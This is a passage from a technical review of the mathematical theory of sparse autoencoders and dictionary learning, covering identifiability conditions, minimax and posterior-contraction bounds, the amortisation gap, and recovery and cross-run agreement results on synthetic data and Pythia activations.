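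Garfinkle and Hillar prove that almost every overcomplete dictionary satisfies the spark condition if 2k is at most d. In 768 dimensions this allows up to 384 active atoms. "Almost every" means that a dictionary drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfies the condition with probability one. The dictionary could still come very close to violating the condition, and then a little noise could lead to large errors.

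Compressed sensing theory, which describes when sparse codes can be recovered with a known dictionary, offers more stability. Hillar and Sommer explain that a random dictionary usually allows accurate recovery if d is at least Ck log(K/k), where C is a constant. For the Pythia SAE, k log(K/k) is about 185, so a width of d = 768 is enough if C is at most about 4.

With 40 active atoms, coherence therefore can't guarantee recovery, though recovery may still succeed. The more favourable results depend on typical codes or dictionaries, which training may not produce. SAE weights are never negative, so any cancellation must come from the signs of the inner products between atoms. If features that often occur together also have similar directions, their contributions will tend to add up rather than cancel.

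### How many tokens any method needs

The token counts so far are sufficient for particular proofs, and a better method might need fewer. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, instead study the minimax risk, the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve, however much computation it uses. They measure error as the expected sum of squared differences between the entries of the true and estimated dictionaries.

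The proof uses a set of dictionaries that are far apart but produce similar data. A method with a small enough error could tell which of them generated the data. Fano's inequality, from information theory, limits how reliably any method can do this with a given number of tokens, so it also limits how accurately any method can estimate the dictionary.

For codes with k active atoms chosen uniformly at random, and a dictionary with δ_k of at most 1/2, the minimax risk is at least about

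K² / (1600 × SNR × T)

once T is large enough. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the expected squared length of Dz divided by that of the noise. At a fixed SNR, the number of tokens must therefore grow faster than K² for the total error to vanish. Dividing by K gives a bound on the average error per atom, which only requires T to grow faster than K.

The table compares these requirements for d = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40. It leaves out unspecified constants and does not account for whether the dictionary satisfies the other conditions.

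| Result | What the count means | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | enough for uniqueness, without noise | 10^98 |
| Gribonval and colleagues | enough for a local minimum near the truth | 5 × 10^13 |
| Jung and colleagues | K², the necessary order for any method | 2 × 10^7 |
| Pythia SAE | tokens used in training | 5 × 10^8 |

The Pythia training set is about 30 times K². At an SNR of 5, the lower bound on the total squared error is about four millionths, compared with a total squared length of 4,096 for the dictionary's atoms. The bound therefore doesn't rule out accurate recovery at this size, but it doesn't show that recovery is possible either, because its proof lets the method use the true codes and so leaves out much of the difficulty of learning a dictionary.

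Jung and colleagues show that a simple method can nearly reach the bound in one special case. The true dictionary must be close to the identity matrix, the codes must contain only −1, 0 and 1, and the noise must be small in each coordinate, though larger in total than the signal. The method rounds each activation to estimate its code, then averages the activations to estimate the atoms. It works because the analyst already knows roughly what the atoms are.

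### A posterior for dictionaries and codes

None of these results concerns a posterior. Gao, van der Vaart and Zhou (2018), in *A General Framework for Bayes Structured Linear Models*, prove a contraction theorem that includes dictionary learning as one of its examples. They arrange the activations in a d-by-T matrix

X = DZ + W,

where each column of Z is the code for one token and W is noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The codes contain only −1, 0 and 1, although the result extends to any finite set of values. The number of atoms K can't exceed d or T, which excludes overcomplete dictionaries.

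The prior first draws K and k, with a penalty for complexity. It then draws Z uniformly from the matrices that have at most k nonzero entries per column and linearly independent rows. Finally, it draws D with density proportional to exp(−λ‖DZ‖_F), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The analyst does not need to know the true K or k.

The theorem measures prediction error, the squared distance between the posterior's DZ and the true one. With posterior probability close to 1, it is at most a constant multiple of

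dK + Tk log(eK/k).

The first term is the number of entries in the dictionary. The second is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible code matrices, so it measures how hard it is to find the codes. If this rate is below dT, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

More tokens reduce only part of the error. Dividing by dT gives the average squared error per entry,

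K/T + (k/d) log(eK/k),

and the second term does not contain T. The table shows both terms for 768 atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active, leaving out the constant.

| Tokens | Dictionary term | Code term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.077 | 0.21 |
| 1 million | 0.00077 | 0.21 |
| 512 million | 0.0000015 | 0.21 |

Each new token adds data for estimating the shared dictionary, but it also adds a new code to infer from that token's d noisy numbers. If the atoms are long compared with the noise, it may be possible to identify the codes exactly and do much better than the theorem's bound, which also has to cover short atoms.

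A small prediction error also does not imply that the atoms are correct. Suppose there are two atoms, a and b, and the only codes in the data are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Every activation is then a + b or a − b, plus noise. A dictionary with the atoms a + b and a − b gives the same product DZ with one active atom per token instead of two. The prior gives this sparser description more probability, so with enough tokens the posterior would concentrate on the wrong atoms while predicting the activations well. Garfinkle and Hillar avoid such cases by requiring varied codes, a condition that Gao and colleagues' theorem lacks.

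For sparse regression, where the dictionary is known, Gao and colleagues use a condition similar to restricted isometry to get from prediction error to error in the codes. They don't do this for an unknown dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar's stability theorem could provide that step, but it requires a small error on every token. The bound on the average error per token doesn't shrink as T grows, because of the code term, so combining the two theorems would not show that the posterior finds the atoms, however many tokens there are.

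Gao and colleagues' framework also covers activations that no sparse dictionary fits exactly. Their oracle inequality compares the posterior's prediction error with that of any dictionary and codes of the allowed form. With high probability, the posterior's error is at most slightly more than the comparison's squared error plus a constant multiple of dK + Tk log(eK/k), where K and k are the comparison's values. The posterior therefore predicts almost as well as the best sparse approximation, up to that extra term, but its atoms may not resemble the approximation's.

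### Contraction around the dictionary itself

One way to obtain a result for D is to average over the codes, as Li and colleagues did with the matrix A. If the codes are independent draws from a known distribution, the distribution of each activation depends only on D and the noise, so the number of unknowns stays at dK as more tokens are added.

A 2004 ICA theorem by Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen implies that this distribution determines D up to the order and scale of its atoms if the K weights in each code are independent, none is normally distributed, and no two atoms are parallel. A weight that is usually zero and otherwise normal counts as non-normal. The result holds even if D is overcomplete and the data include independent normal noise.

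For fixed d and K, posterior consistency follows from Schwartz's theorem. If the atoms have length one, the noise variance is known and the prior covers all such dictionaries, the posterior concentrates on the true activation distribution. Since that distribution determines D, and the set of possible dictionaries is closed and bounded, the posterior also concentrates on D, up to the order and signs of its atoms.

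This guarantee covers the features themselves, but it gives no rate, so it can't be used to determine whether 512 million tokens are enough for 4,096 atoms or how the required number grows with K. Gao and colleagues give an explicit rate, but only for the product DZ and for at most d atoms. Certifying an SAE would require an explicit error bound for the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary, and neither argument provides one. The consistency argument also assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the codes, which nobody observes in a language model.

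## Why a guarantee for a posterior does not cover a trained autoencoder

The consistency argument for overcomplete dictionaries concerns a posterior, whereas SAE training returns a single dictionary. Although the training loss has a Bayesian interpretation, a guarantee for the posterior does not carry over to the trained dictionary. There are several gaps between the two, and more computing can close only some of them.

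### The training loss as a posterior mode

Suppose the noise in x = Dz + ε is normal with variance σ² in every coordinate, and each weight has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−τ|z|). For a given dictionary, the posterior density of a token's code is then proportional to

exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) − τ‖z‖₁).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² gives, up to a constant,

‖x − Dz‖² + 2σ²τ‖z‖₁.

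This is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²τ. The code that minimises it is therefore the posterior mode, where the posterior density is highest. (SAE weights cannot be negative, so strictly the prior is the positive half of a Laplace distribution.) With a uniform prior over dictionaries of unit-length atoms, minimising the total loss over all tokens gives the joint mode of the dictionary and all the codes.

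Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe SAE training this way in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, with the encoder replacing a separate search for each token's mode. They object to the prior because it treats different tokens' codes as independent.

### Best codes and average codes

The consistency argument relies on averaging over all codes that could have produced a token, whereas the SAE loss uses only the best one. Using only the best code can lead to the wrong dictionary even if the model is correct, the data are unlimited and the optimiser is perfect.

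In a simple example, two true atoms lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with independent Laplace weights of average absolute value 1 and no noise. They reconstruct every token exactly, and the L1 norm of the weights averages 2. If we spread the atoms symmetrically to 72 degrees apart, they still reconstruct every token exactly, but the average L1 norm falls to 1.94, so the loss is lower for these wrong atoms than for the true ones.

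Averaging over codes corrects this. Atoms closer to perpendicular spread the same codes over a larger area, which lowers the probability density of each activation. The true atoms then have the higher log-likelihood, by about 0.04 per token. After 1,000 tokens, the posterior odds in their favour are typically around e^37.

The bias can disappear if many weights are exactly zero, as in Wu and Yu's results, but weights drawn from a Laplace distribution are never exactly zero. Where the bias exists, a better optimiser would find the wrong dictionary more reliably.

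### A good mode with a poor posterior

The mode and the posterior can also disagree about the codes when the dictionary is known. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, prove this for n unknown weights, each observed once with normal noise of variance 1. Under a Laplace prior with rate τ, the mode is the LASSO, a standard estimator for sparse problems. Its error is close to the best possible when τ = √(2 log n). But if all the true weights are zero, there is a constant δ > 0 such that the posterior probability of being within distance δ√n/τ of the truth tends to zero as n grows.

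For 4,096 weights, the threshold τ is about 4.1. The LASSO sets every observation smaller than τ to zero, so when all the true weights are zero, it recovers them exactly in about 83% of data sets. A typical draw from the posterior is at a distance of about 22 from the true weights and has no weights equal to zero.

The difference in accuracy is smaller when more features are active. With 40 large weights, a posterior draw's error is about 35, and the LASSO's is about 27 because it shrinks each weight by 4.1. But every draw still has all 4,096 features active, so the posterior cannot be used to decide which features are present.

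Castillo and colleagues trace the problem to τ, which has to be large to shrink the weights of absent features towards zero but small to avoid shrinking the others. A spike-and-slab prior separates these tasks by first drawing the number of nonzero weights, with a steep penalty on large numbers, then choosing which weights are nonzero, and then drawing their sizes. If small groups of atoms are far enough from linear dependence, the posterior's error is of order √(k log K) for unit-length atoms and noise of variance 1. If the active features' weights are also large enough, the posterior concentrates on exactly the right set of features.

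*Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) shows that a continuous prior with a dominant peak at zero and heavy, flat tails does as well as a spike-and-slab prior.

These theorems assume a known dictionary and do not apply to an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, which corresponds to the Laplace prior. Even with a better prior, a theorem about where most of the posterior probability lies would not necessarily cover the mode, because a tall, narrow peak can hold very little probability.

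### What one pass through the encoder can miss

An SAE does not compute even the posterior mode exactly. Its encoder applies one learned formula to every token, and the accuracy lost as a result is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard SAE encoder must have this gap if the dictionary is overcomplete and at least two features can be active together.

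The three atoms 120 degrees apart in a plane illustrate the proof. If at most two are active, with positive weights, each activation has only one possible code. Suppose the encoder computes the first weight as ReLU(w·x + b). This is correct for the first atom alone at every strength only if w·d₁ = 1 and b = 0. It remains correct when another atom is also active only if w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. But the three atoms sum to zero, so their products with w must also sum to zero, whereas the required values sum to 1. With w = d₁ and b = 0, for instance, the encoder gives the first atom a weight of 0.5 instead of 1 when the first two atoms are both active at strength 1.

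In general, the encoder's matrix times the dictionary would have to be the K-by-K identity matrix, which has rank K, but a product that passes through d dimensions has rank at most d. The theorem rules out an encoder that recovers every sparse code exactly, but not one that approximates typical codes well. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result for posterior probabilities, assuming on/off features and normal noise. If some other atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to a feature's atom, no function of a single projection w·x + b gives the exact probability that the feature is present. This is because of an effect called explaining away. Wet grass suggests that a sprinkler was on, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes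 the likelier explanation. How much one piece of evidence counts therefore depends on the rest, and a fixed projection cannot capture this. The result covers ReLU encoders but not TopK encoders, in which each feature's firing depends on all the others.

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each encoder by the average correlation between true and recovered features, where 1 is perfect. Even when they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

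On GPT-2 Small, where nobody knows the true codes, the encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed activations slightly better than the SAE did, with fewer active features. Its features had a median score of 0.83 on an automated interpretability test, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE's. But features from an iterative method scored no better than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues suspect this was due to poor training.

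More computation can close the gap between the encoder's code and the mode. For a fixed dictionary, the L1 problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima. Iterative algorithms can solve it for each token to any desired accuracy, and a standard calculation bounds the remaining error. The resulting codes are optimal for that dictionary, but the dictionary may be wrong.

### Where training stops

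*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the dictionary matters by replacing trained SAEs' encoders with FISTA, an iterative algorithm for the L1 problem, while keeping their learned dictionaries. Recovery of the true features barely improved. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on the same kind of correlation measure for up to 10,000 features, so the learned dictionary was the main problem.

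Alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates worked well on small problems. For 100 features in 47 dimensions, the method's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with 1,000 training samples, and SAEs did not reach that level even with more data. With 10,000 features, the alternating method's score fell to about 0.3.

Errors in the encoder and the dictionary can also reinforce each other, because wrong codes give misleading updates to the atoms. A ReLU feature that never fires gets no gradient. In O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, 11% of the SAE's features were dead in this way, even though training periodically reset such features.

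An autoencoder learns rare features slowly even if they do fire. Vafaii and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank, this factor is at least 16,384 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. For Adam, the usual SAE optimiser, they derive a corresponding factor of at least 128 under simplifying assumptions.

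Longer training or a better optimiser can fix slow learning. The loss may also have spurious minima, and although restarts may find a lower loss, they do not show that it is the lowest possible. Andreas Tillmann proved in 2015 that finding the best dictionary under a fixed limit on active atoms is NP-hard.

### The cost of sampling the posterior

Sampling from the posterior would avoid the problems with modes and encoders. In the largest simulations by Li and colleagues, the feature matrix had 150 objects and ten true features, or about 1,500 entries. Their algorithm updates these entries one at a time, so a run with 11 linked chains of 1,000 steps requires roughly 16 million updates.

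The code matrix of the Pythia SAE covers 512 million tokens and 4,096 features, so it has about two trillion entries. One pass through it with one chain would take over 100,000 times as many updates as one of those runs. One pass is still feasible, because with the dictionary held fixed it would take roughly a sixth as much arithmetic as training the SAE.

The harder problem is the number of passes and chains. As a rule of thumb, the number of linked chains must grow with the square root of the number of unknowns, so 11 chains would become about 400,000. There is also no general way to confirm that a sampler has found all the important regions. In 2015, Castillo and colleagues put the practical limit for spike-and-slab methods at hundreds or thousands of weights, even with a known dictionary.

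### What a theorem about variational posteriors could add

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses a family of simple distributions, such as those that treat all features as independent, and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The posterior is unknown, but the free energy,

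F = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(x),

can be computed without it. For a fixed dictionary, p(x) does not depend on q, so minimising F also minimises the divergence.

A contraction theorem can carry over to q if the divergence is small enough. Let U be the set of values far from the truth, and Π(U) its posterior probability. Then

q(U) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/Π(U)).

For example, if the posterior gives U a probability of e^−1000 and the divergence is 50, q gives U at most about 5%. Fengshuo Zhang and Chao Gao developed this idea into a general theorem in 2020. Their theorem bounds the squared error of the variational posterior, up to a constant, by the squared contraction rate plus the expected divergence divided by the sample size.

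The theorem assumes that q is the best member of its family, so it does not cover an algorithm that stops at a local optimum. It also assumes that the posterior probability of distant values is exponentially small and that the family contains a good approximation. Kolyan Ray and Botond Szabó showed that a simple family is good enough for sparse regression with a spike-and-slab prior and a known design, which corresponds to a known dictionary. But they found that the usual algorithm was sensitive to the order in which it updated the weights.

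Learning a dictionary is harder because every token has its own code. When atoms overlap, evidence for one feature can be evidence against another, so a q that treats features as independent differs from the posterior on each token. If the divergence averages c per token, the total over T tokens is cT, and dividing by T leaves c, so the error bound does not shrink to zero however many tokens there are. Learning D by minimising F can also bias the result towards dictionaries for which the approximation works well, such as those whose atoms overlap less. More computing would not help unless it was used to fit a richer family of distributions.

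### Variational autoencoders for activations

Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, a variational alternative to the SAE whose features are either on or off. It replaces the encoder with repeated updates to the probability that each feature is on for a given token, so that overlapping features compete to explain the activation. It also rescales the dictionary updates so that it learns rare features faster.

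BeFOND, trained with about 524,000 atoms on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, scored 0.827 on a test of whether interventions change one attribute and leave others alone. The best standard SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748. BeFOND's accuracy at detecting concepts with a single feature was 0.789, against 0.774 for the best such SAE. Another variational method, which used Adam to learn the dictionary, did worse than the standard SAEs on both tests (0.685 and 0.751), so a variational objective alone does not explain BeFOND's results.

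*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes adding random noise to each weight to limit how much information a feature can carry. If the noise has the same variance as the weight, the limit is half a bit per token. This is meant to control how specific the features become, which otherwise depends on dictionary size.

BeFOND uses probabilities to describe uncertainty about the codes, but it learns a single dictionary. A theorem about a variational posterior for the dictionary D would also require a distribution over dictionaries.

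## Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

Some theorems are about SAEs directly rather than about a posterior. Most of them assume that a true dictionary exists and concern whether an SAE finds it. The most detailed one instead concerns whether two SAEs trained on the same activations must end up with the same dictionary and codes. Recovery implies this agreement, since runs that all come close to the truth also come close to each other, but agreement doesn't imply recovery, because all runs could be wrong in the same way.

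### Features that rarely occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, ask whether noiseless activations determine the true features when nobody knows how many there are. They prove that this is approximately the case under four conditions:

- Each token has at most k active features, all with positive weights, and k stays constant as the number of features K grows.
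- A feature's average weight on the tokens where it is active does not shrink towards zero.
- Among the tokens with one feature, the share that also has any given second feature is far below 1/√K.
- Any two true atoms are nearly perpendicular.

The key step of the proof is to show that the table of codes has an approximate inverse. This inverse exists because averaging all the activations that contain a given feature gives a vector that points almost exactly along that feature's atom. Every one of these activations includes the atom, while the other atoms vary from token to token and each appears in only a small share of them.

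Their definition of recovery allows for splitting, in which another decomposition replaces a feature with several that add up to it. But the theorem compares only decompositions that meet all its conditions, and those conditions exclude the simplest kinds of splitting. Near-copies of an atom would not be perpendicular to each other, and parts that always appear together would exceed the limit on co-occurrence.

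The co-occurrence limit is hard to meet. For 4,096 features, 1/√K is 1.6%. If each token had 40 features picked at random, any given feature would be present on about 1% of another feature's tokens, which leaves little room for features to be associated. A feature for French verbs breaks the limit, because every token that has it also has the feature for French. The limit also seems to matter for training. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where 1/√K is 6%, the share of features that an SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached this value.

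### A training algorithm with a guarantee

Even if activations determine the features, training might not find them. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) analysed training in the conference version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They found that a unit (one hidden component of the SAE and its atom) learns a feature most reliably when it fires about as often as the feature occurs.

Their algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, therefore controls firing rates directly. It divides the units into groups with different target rates, for instance from 10% down to 0.01%. Gradient descent adjusts the weights but not the biases. The algorithm periodically lowers the bias of any unit that fires more often than its target and raises the bias of any unit that almost never fires.

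The theorem covers a simplified version with a single target rate r. The K true atoms have independent normal entries, and each token contains k of them, picked at random, with equal weights. If r is in a suitable range and the SAE has enough units, with high probability each true atom has at least one unit aligned with it after a fixed number of training steps, and the cosine similarity between the two tends to 1 as K grows. For large k, the suitable range runs roughly from each atom's frequency f = k/K up to the smaller of √f and df.

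Roughly K/r^k units are enough. At the start, a unit's response to a random token is approximately normal, and its bias lets through only the top fraction r of responses. To learn a feature, the unit must start so close to the feature's atom that the feature can activate it almost on its own, even though the feature's weight is only 1/√k. A unit starts that close with probability about r^k.

With three features per token and r = 1%, the theorem requires a million units per feature, although eight per feature were enough in the simulations with 256 features. With 40 features per token, it requires 10^80. Unlike most such theorems, it covers a trained network, but not one of any practical size. It also guarantees only that each feature has at least one good unit, and an analyst would not know which units those were.

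On synthetic data where half the tokens had 3 active features and half had 20, the full algorithm recovered all 128 features at a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A TopK SAE recovered 98% with k set to 20, but only 23% with k set to 50. The new algorithm also depends on its settings, and recovered only 4% with a badly chosen range of target rates.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues also trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, from six random starting points. On average, 0.37% of the units (about 240) had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% (about 210) for TopK. An SAE with an L1 penalty was more consistent than either by most of their criteria.

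### Right atoms, wrong codes

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the SAE with the lowest possible loss instead of the one that training reaches. The paper assumes that x = Dz without noise and that the features are independent, with positive weights when active. Its SAE uses the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, and has no biases or sparsity penalty.

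They conclude that the true atoms minimise the loss if the overlapping ones form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The SAE's code is then ReLU(D^T D z), which can differ from the true code z when several features are active. Suppose two features have opposite atoms and weights of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is 0.2 along the first atom, so the SAE gives weights of 0.2 and 0. With three atoms 120 degrees apart and weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0.

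These two failures have different causes. No method could recover the opposite pair, because weights of 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. In the second case, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would also produce the same activation, and a search for a sparse code would find them, so part of the error is an amortisation gap.

Neither failure occurs when only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the true atoms are optimal and the codes are correct if no two atoms have a positive inner product. They also prove that this optimum is unique if the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features.

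At most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive inner products with one another, so the condition on inner products excludes 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. It also excludes Cui and colleagues' own simulations, which have 200 features in 20 dimensions. Even so, units in those simulations responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser, as the theory would suggest.

A second problem is that the loss does not reward sparse codes. With ReLU, four atoms that point both ways along two perpendicular axes in a plane reconstruct every activation in that plane exactly, whichever way the axes point. If the true features form a triangle and the SAE has a fourth unit, these atoms have a lower loss than the true ones when two features can be active together. If the true features are such a set of four, every rotated copy also has zero loss, even when only one feature is active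 at a time. So neither the formula for the optimum nor its uniqueness holds as generally as Cui and colleagues state. These examples strengthen their warning that a low loss does not guarantee recovery.

They propose multiplying the reconstruction error in each coordinate by its own factor, with smaller factors for coordinates that mix more features. If the SAE has the true atoms and its code is wrong by r, the squared error in the code is ‖r‖², but the loss is only ‖Dr‖². The factors can bring these two quantities closer together in some cases, but not for the opposite pair. There, r is (0.8, 0.8) and its two entries cancel in the activation, so the reconstruction error is zero in every coordinate and the loss stays at zero whatever the factors are.

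On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can use a description of a unit to predict the unit's firing, so a higher score does not show that the unit matches a true feature.

### Where training can stall

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies where gradient descent could get stuck. The theory also covers models related to SAEs, such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input.

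Tang and colleagues simplify the loss by considering only tokens with exactly one active feature. If the features are independent, this changes the loss by at most a²C, where a bounds the average number of active features per token and C is the largest squared error on any token. The bound is therefore useful only when a is well below 1. With 40 active features per token, it is 1,600C, and in their own benchmark, which has ten, it is 100C.

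The simplified loss is piecewise biconvex. Once we fix which features trigger which units, the loss is convex in the decoder for a given encoder and in the encoder for a given decoder, but not in both together. Similarly, the function (ab − 1)² is convex in a and in b separately, but it has a curve of minima where ab = 1.

The simplified loss is zero whenever the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature on its own. Many solutions can do this, including some that contain none of the true atoms, such as the rotated sets of four.

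Tang and colleagues also describe partial minima, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss. For example, with two perpendicular features and two units, the first unit may respond equally to both features and reconstruct each as half of their sum, while the second unit never fires. The loss is then positive, but its gradient is zero. According to their theorem, such a minimum exists for every assignment that some encoder can produce in which each feature belongs to one unit and at least one unit serves several features.

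The theorem is too general, because the example depends on the two features contributing equally to the loss. If the first feature is slightly more common or stronger, the best decoder weights it more heavily, and then so does the best encoder. Repeating these two steps turns the unit into a detector for the first feature alone. The second unit still never fires, so training can stall, but the result is one missing feature rather than two merged ones. Merged features can remain stable if their atoms have positive inner products.

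Tang and colleagues' account of feature absorption has a similar limit. They prove that if one unit can respond to every breed of dog, some encoder gives one breed its own unit and leaves the original unit to respond to the others. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training leads to it, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee where gradient descent ends up.

As a remedy, they suggest anchoring some atoms to directions that the analyst already knows. Their benchmark had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95 for recovery. Among features that were not anchored, anchoring raised the share that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. A standard ReLU SAE recovered none of these features with or without anchoring.

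### Errors that the objective rewards

Some failures would remain even with better optimisation. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) shows that merging and splitting features can be favourable even under the population objective, which averages over unlimited data. It analyses how much of the still unexplained activation projects above a firing threshold along each candidate direction.

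A simplified score shows how this can happen. Suppose f, a and b are perpendicular atoms of length 1. Half the tokens with f also contain a, the other half also contain b, and a and b sometimes occur alone. A direction's score is the average amount by which tokens with f exceed the threshold along it.

| Direction | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.20 | 0 |
| f + a | 0.31 | 0.11 |
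| 2f + a + b | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The true atom f never has the highest score. At the lower threshold, the best of the three directions merges f with its companions. At the higher threshold, f + a and f + b tie for the best score, which splits f in two.

The merged direction fires on exactly the tokens that contain f, although it is 35 degrees away from the true atom. Cui and colleagues' examples instead have correct atoms but incorrect codes. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* makes the general point that recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering when it is active, or vice versa.

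In this analysis, absorption and differences between runs have another cause. The SAE selects directions one after another, and each selection changes what remains to be explained by the next.

### When two runs must agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Walter Nelson, Theofanis Karaletsos and Francesco Locatello, calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, after reordering the atoms and flipping signs where necessary. This definition doesn't refer to the true features, so we can compare SAEs from different runs on a language model even though we can't compare them with the model's true features.

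Two runs can have the same dictionary but produce different codes. Suppose two atoms in a plane are perpendicular and two more lie between them. Every activation in the plane has an exact code on each pair, so two encoders could use different atoms for the same activation and reconstruct it equally well. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee correct codes.

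Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must nearly agree if both meet four main conditions. The reconstruction error must be at most ε on every token. The other conditions concern supports, where a token's support is the set of atoms active on it:

- **Isometry.** The atoms in any two supports that occur in the data must together satisfy the restricted isometry property, with a constant δ below 1. The classical version covers every possible combination of atoms, while this one covers only observed supports.
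- **Varied supports.** For every atom, some two supports have that atom and no other in common.
- **Varied codes.** The weights on each support must vary in all k directions.

The proof works with the subspace spanned by the k atoms of each support. Varied codes and a low error force each subspace in the first run to lie close to one in the second. Each atom can then be located using two subspaces in the first run that share only that atom. The isometry condition keeps different subspaces well apart, so the matching subspaces in the second run must also share exactly one atom, which must be close to the original. Repeating this for every atom matches the two dictionaries, and the codes must then match too.

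For atoms of length one, the distance between matched atoms is at most

4(1 + 2/α) √k ε / (ζ √(1 − δ)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

ζ measures how varied the codes are. It is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a matrix of k codes that all share one support in the first run and all share one support in the second. The bound on the difference between codes also shrinks in proportion to ε.

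The theorem applies only if

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length one, which limits how large ζ can be. Even with δ = 0 and the largest possible ζ, ε would have to be at most about 0.007 for 40 active atoms. Their most accurate SAE on Pythia-160M has a typical error of 0.38, more than 50 times that limit. Their general formula gives a far smaller ζ, below 10^−3,000 for 4,096 atoms with 40 active, so the explicit bound has no practical use at this size.

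The isometry condition is easier to check, at least approximately. Nelson and colleagues take the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to a token and add up each atom's squared inner products with the other 79. The average of these sums is zero if the atoms are perpendicular and about 0.10 for random atoms in 768 dimensions. Most of their SAEs on synthetic data have averages close to the random value, while the average for the standard TopK SAE on Pythia is 0.18. But δ depends on the worst combination of weights rather than an average, and is typically about 0.75 for 80 random atoms.

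The condition on varied supports could fail for related features. If a feature for French is active whenever a feature for French verbs is, any two supports that share the French verbs feature also share the French feature, so the French verbs feature is never the only atom they have in common.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues worked with GPT-6 Astra to formalise the proofs in Lean, a proof checker, and found that the original condition on varied codes was too weak. The condition required varied codes on each support in the first run, but the proof also needs those codes to share a support in the second run. The revised condition ensures this by requiring the codes to be spread over a region of positive volume. Lean checked the matching argument and its explicit bounds, but not the step that derives the argument's inputs from the revised condition.

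### Agreement on synthetic data and on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues compare four SAEs, each building on the one before. The first is a standard TopK SAE. The second allows negative weights, so it does not need separate atoms for opposite directions. The third adds a training penalty that improves the isometry measure. The fourth replaces the single-pass encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

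Each version was trained several times on the same data from different random starting points. The atoms were then matched between runs, and the sets active on each token were compared. The overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data are noiseless combinations of random atoms, with the same width, dictionary size and number of active atoms as the Pythia SAEs. The error is the mean squared reconstruction error.

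| SAE | Synthetic overlap | Synthetic error | Pythia overlap | Pythia error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| + negative weights | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full version is almost perfectly consistent, even though its typical error of about 0.03 is too large for the theorem to apply. Agreement can therefore be much better than the theorem guarantees. On Pythia, the full version has the lowest error but also the lowest overlap, 0.375. With 40 active atoms, two runs share about 22 of them on a typical token. For the version with the highest overlap, which adds only negative weights, two runs share about 31.

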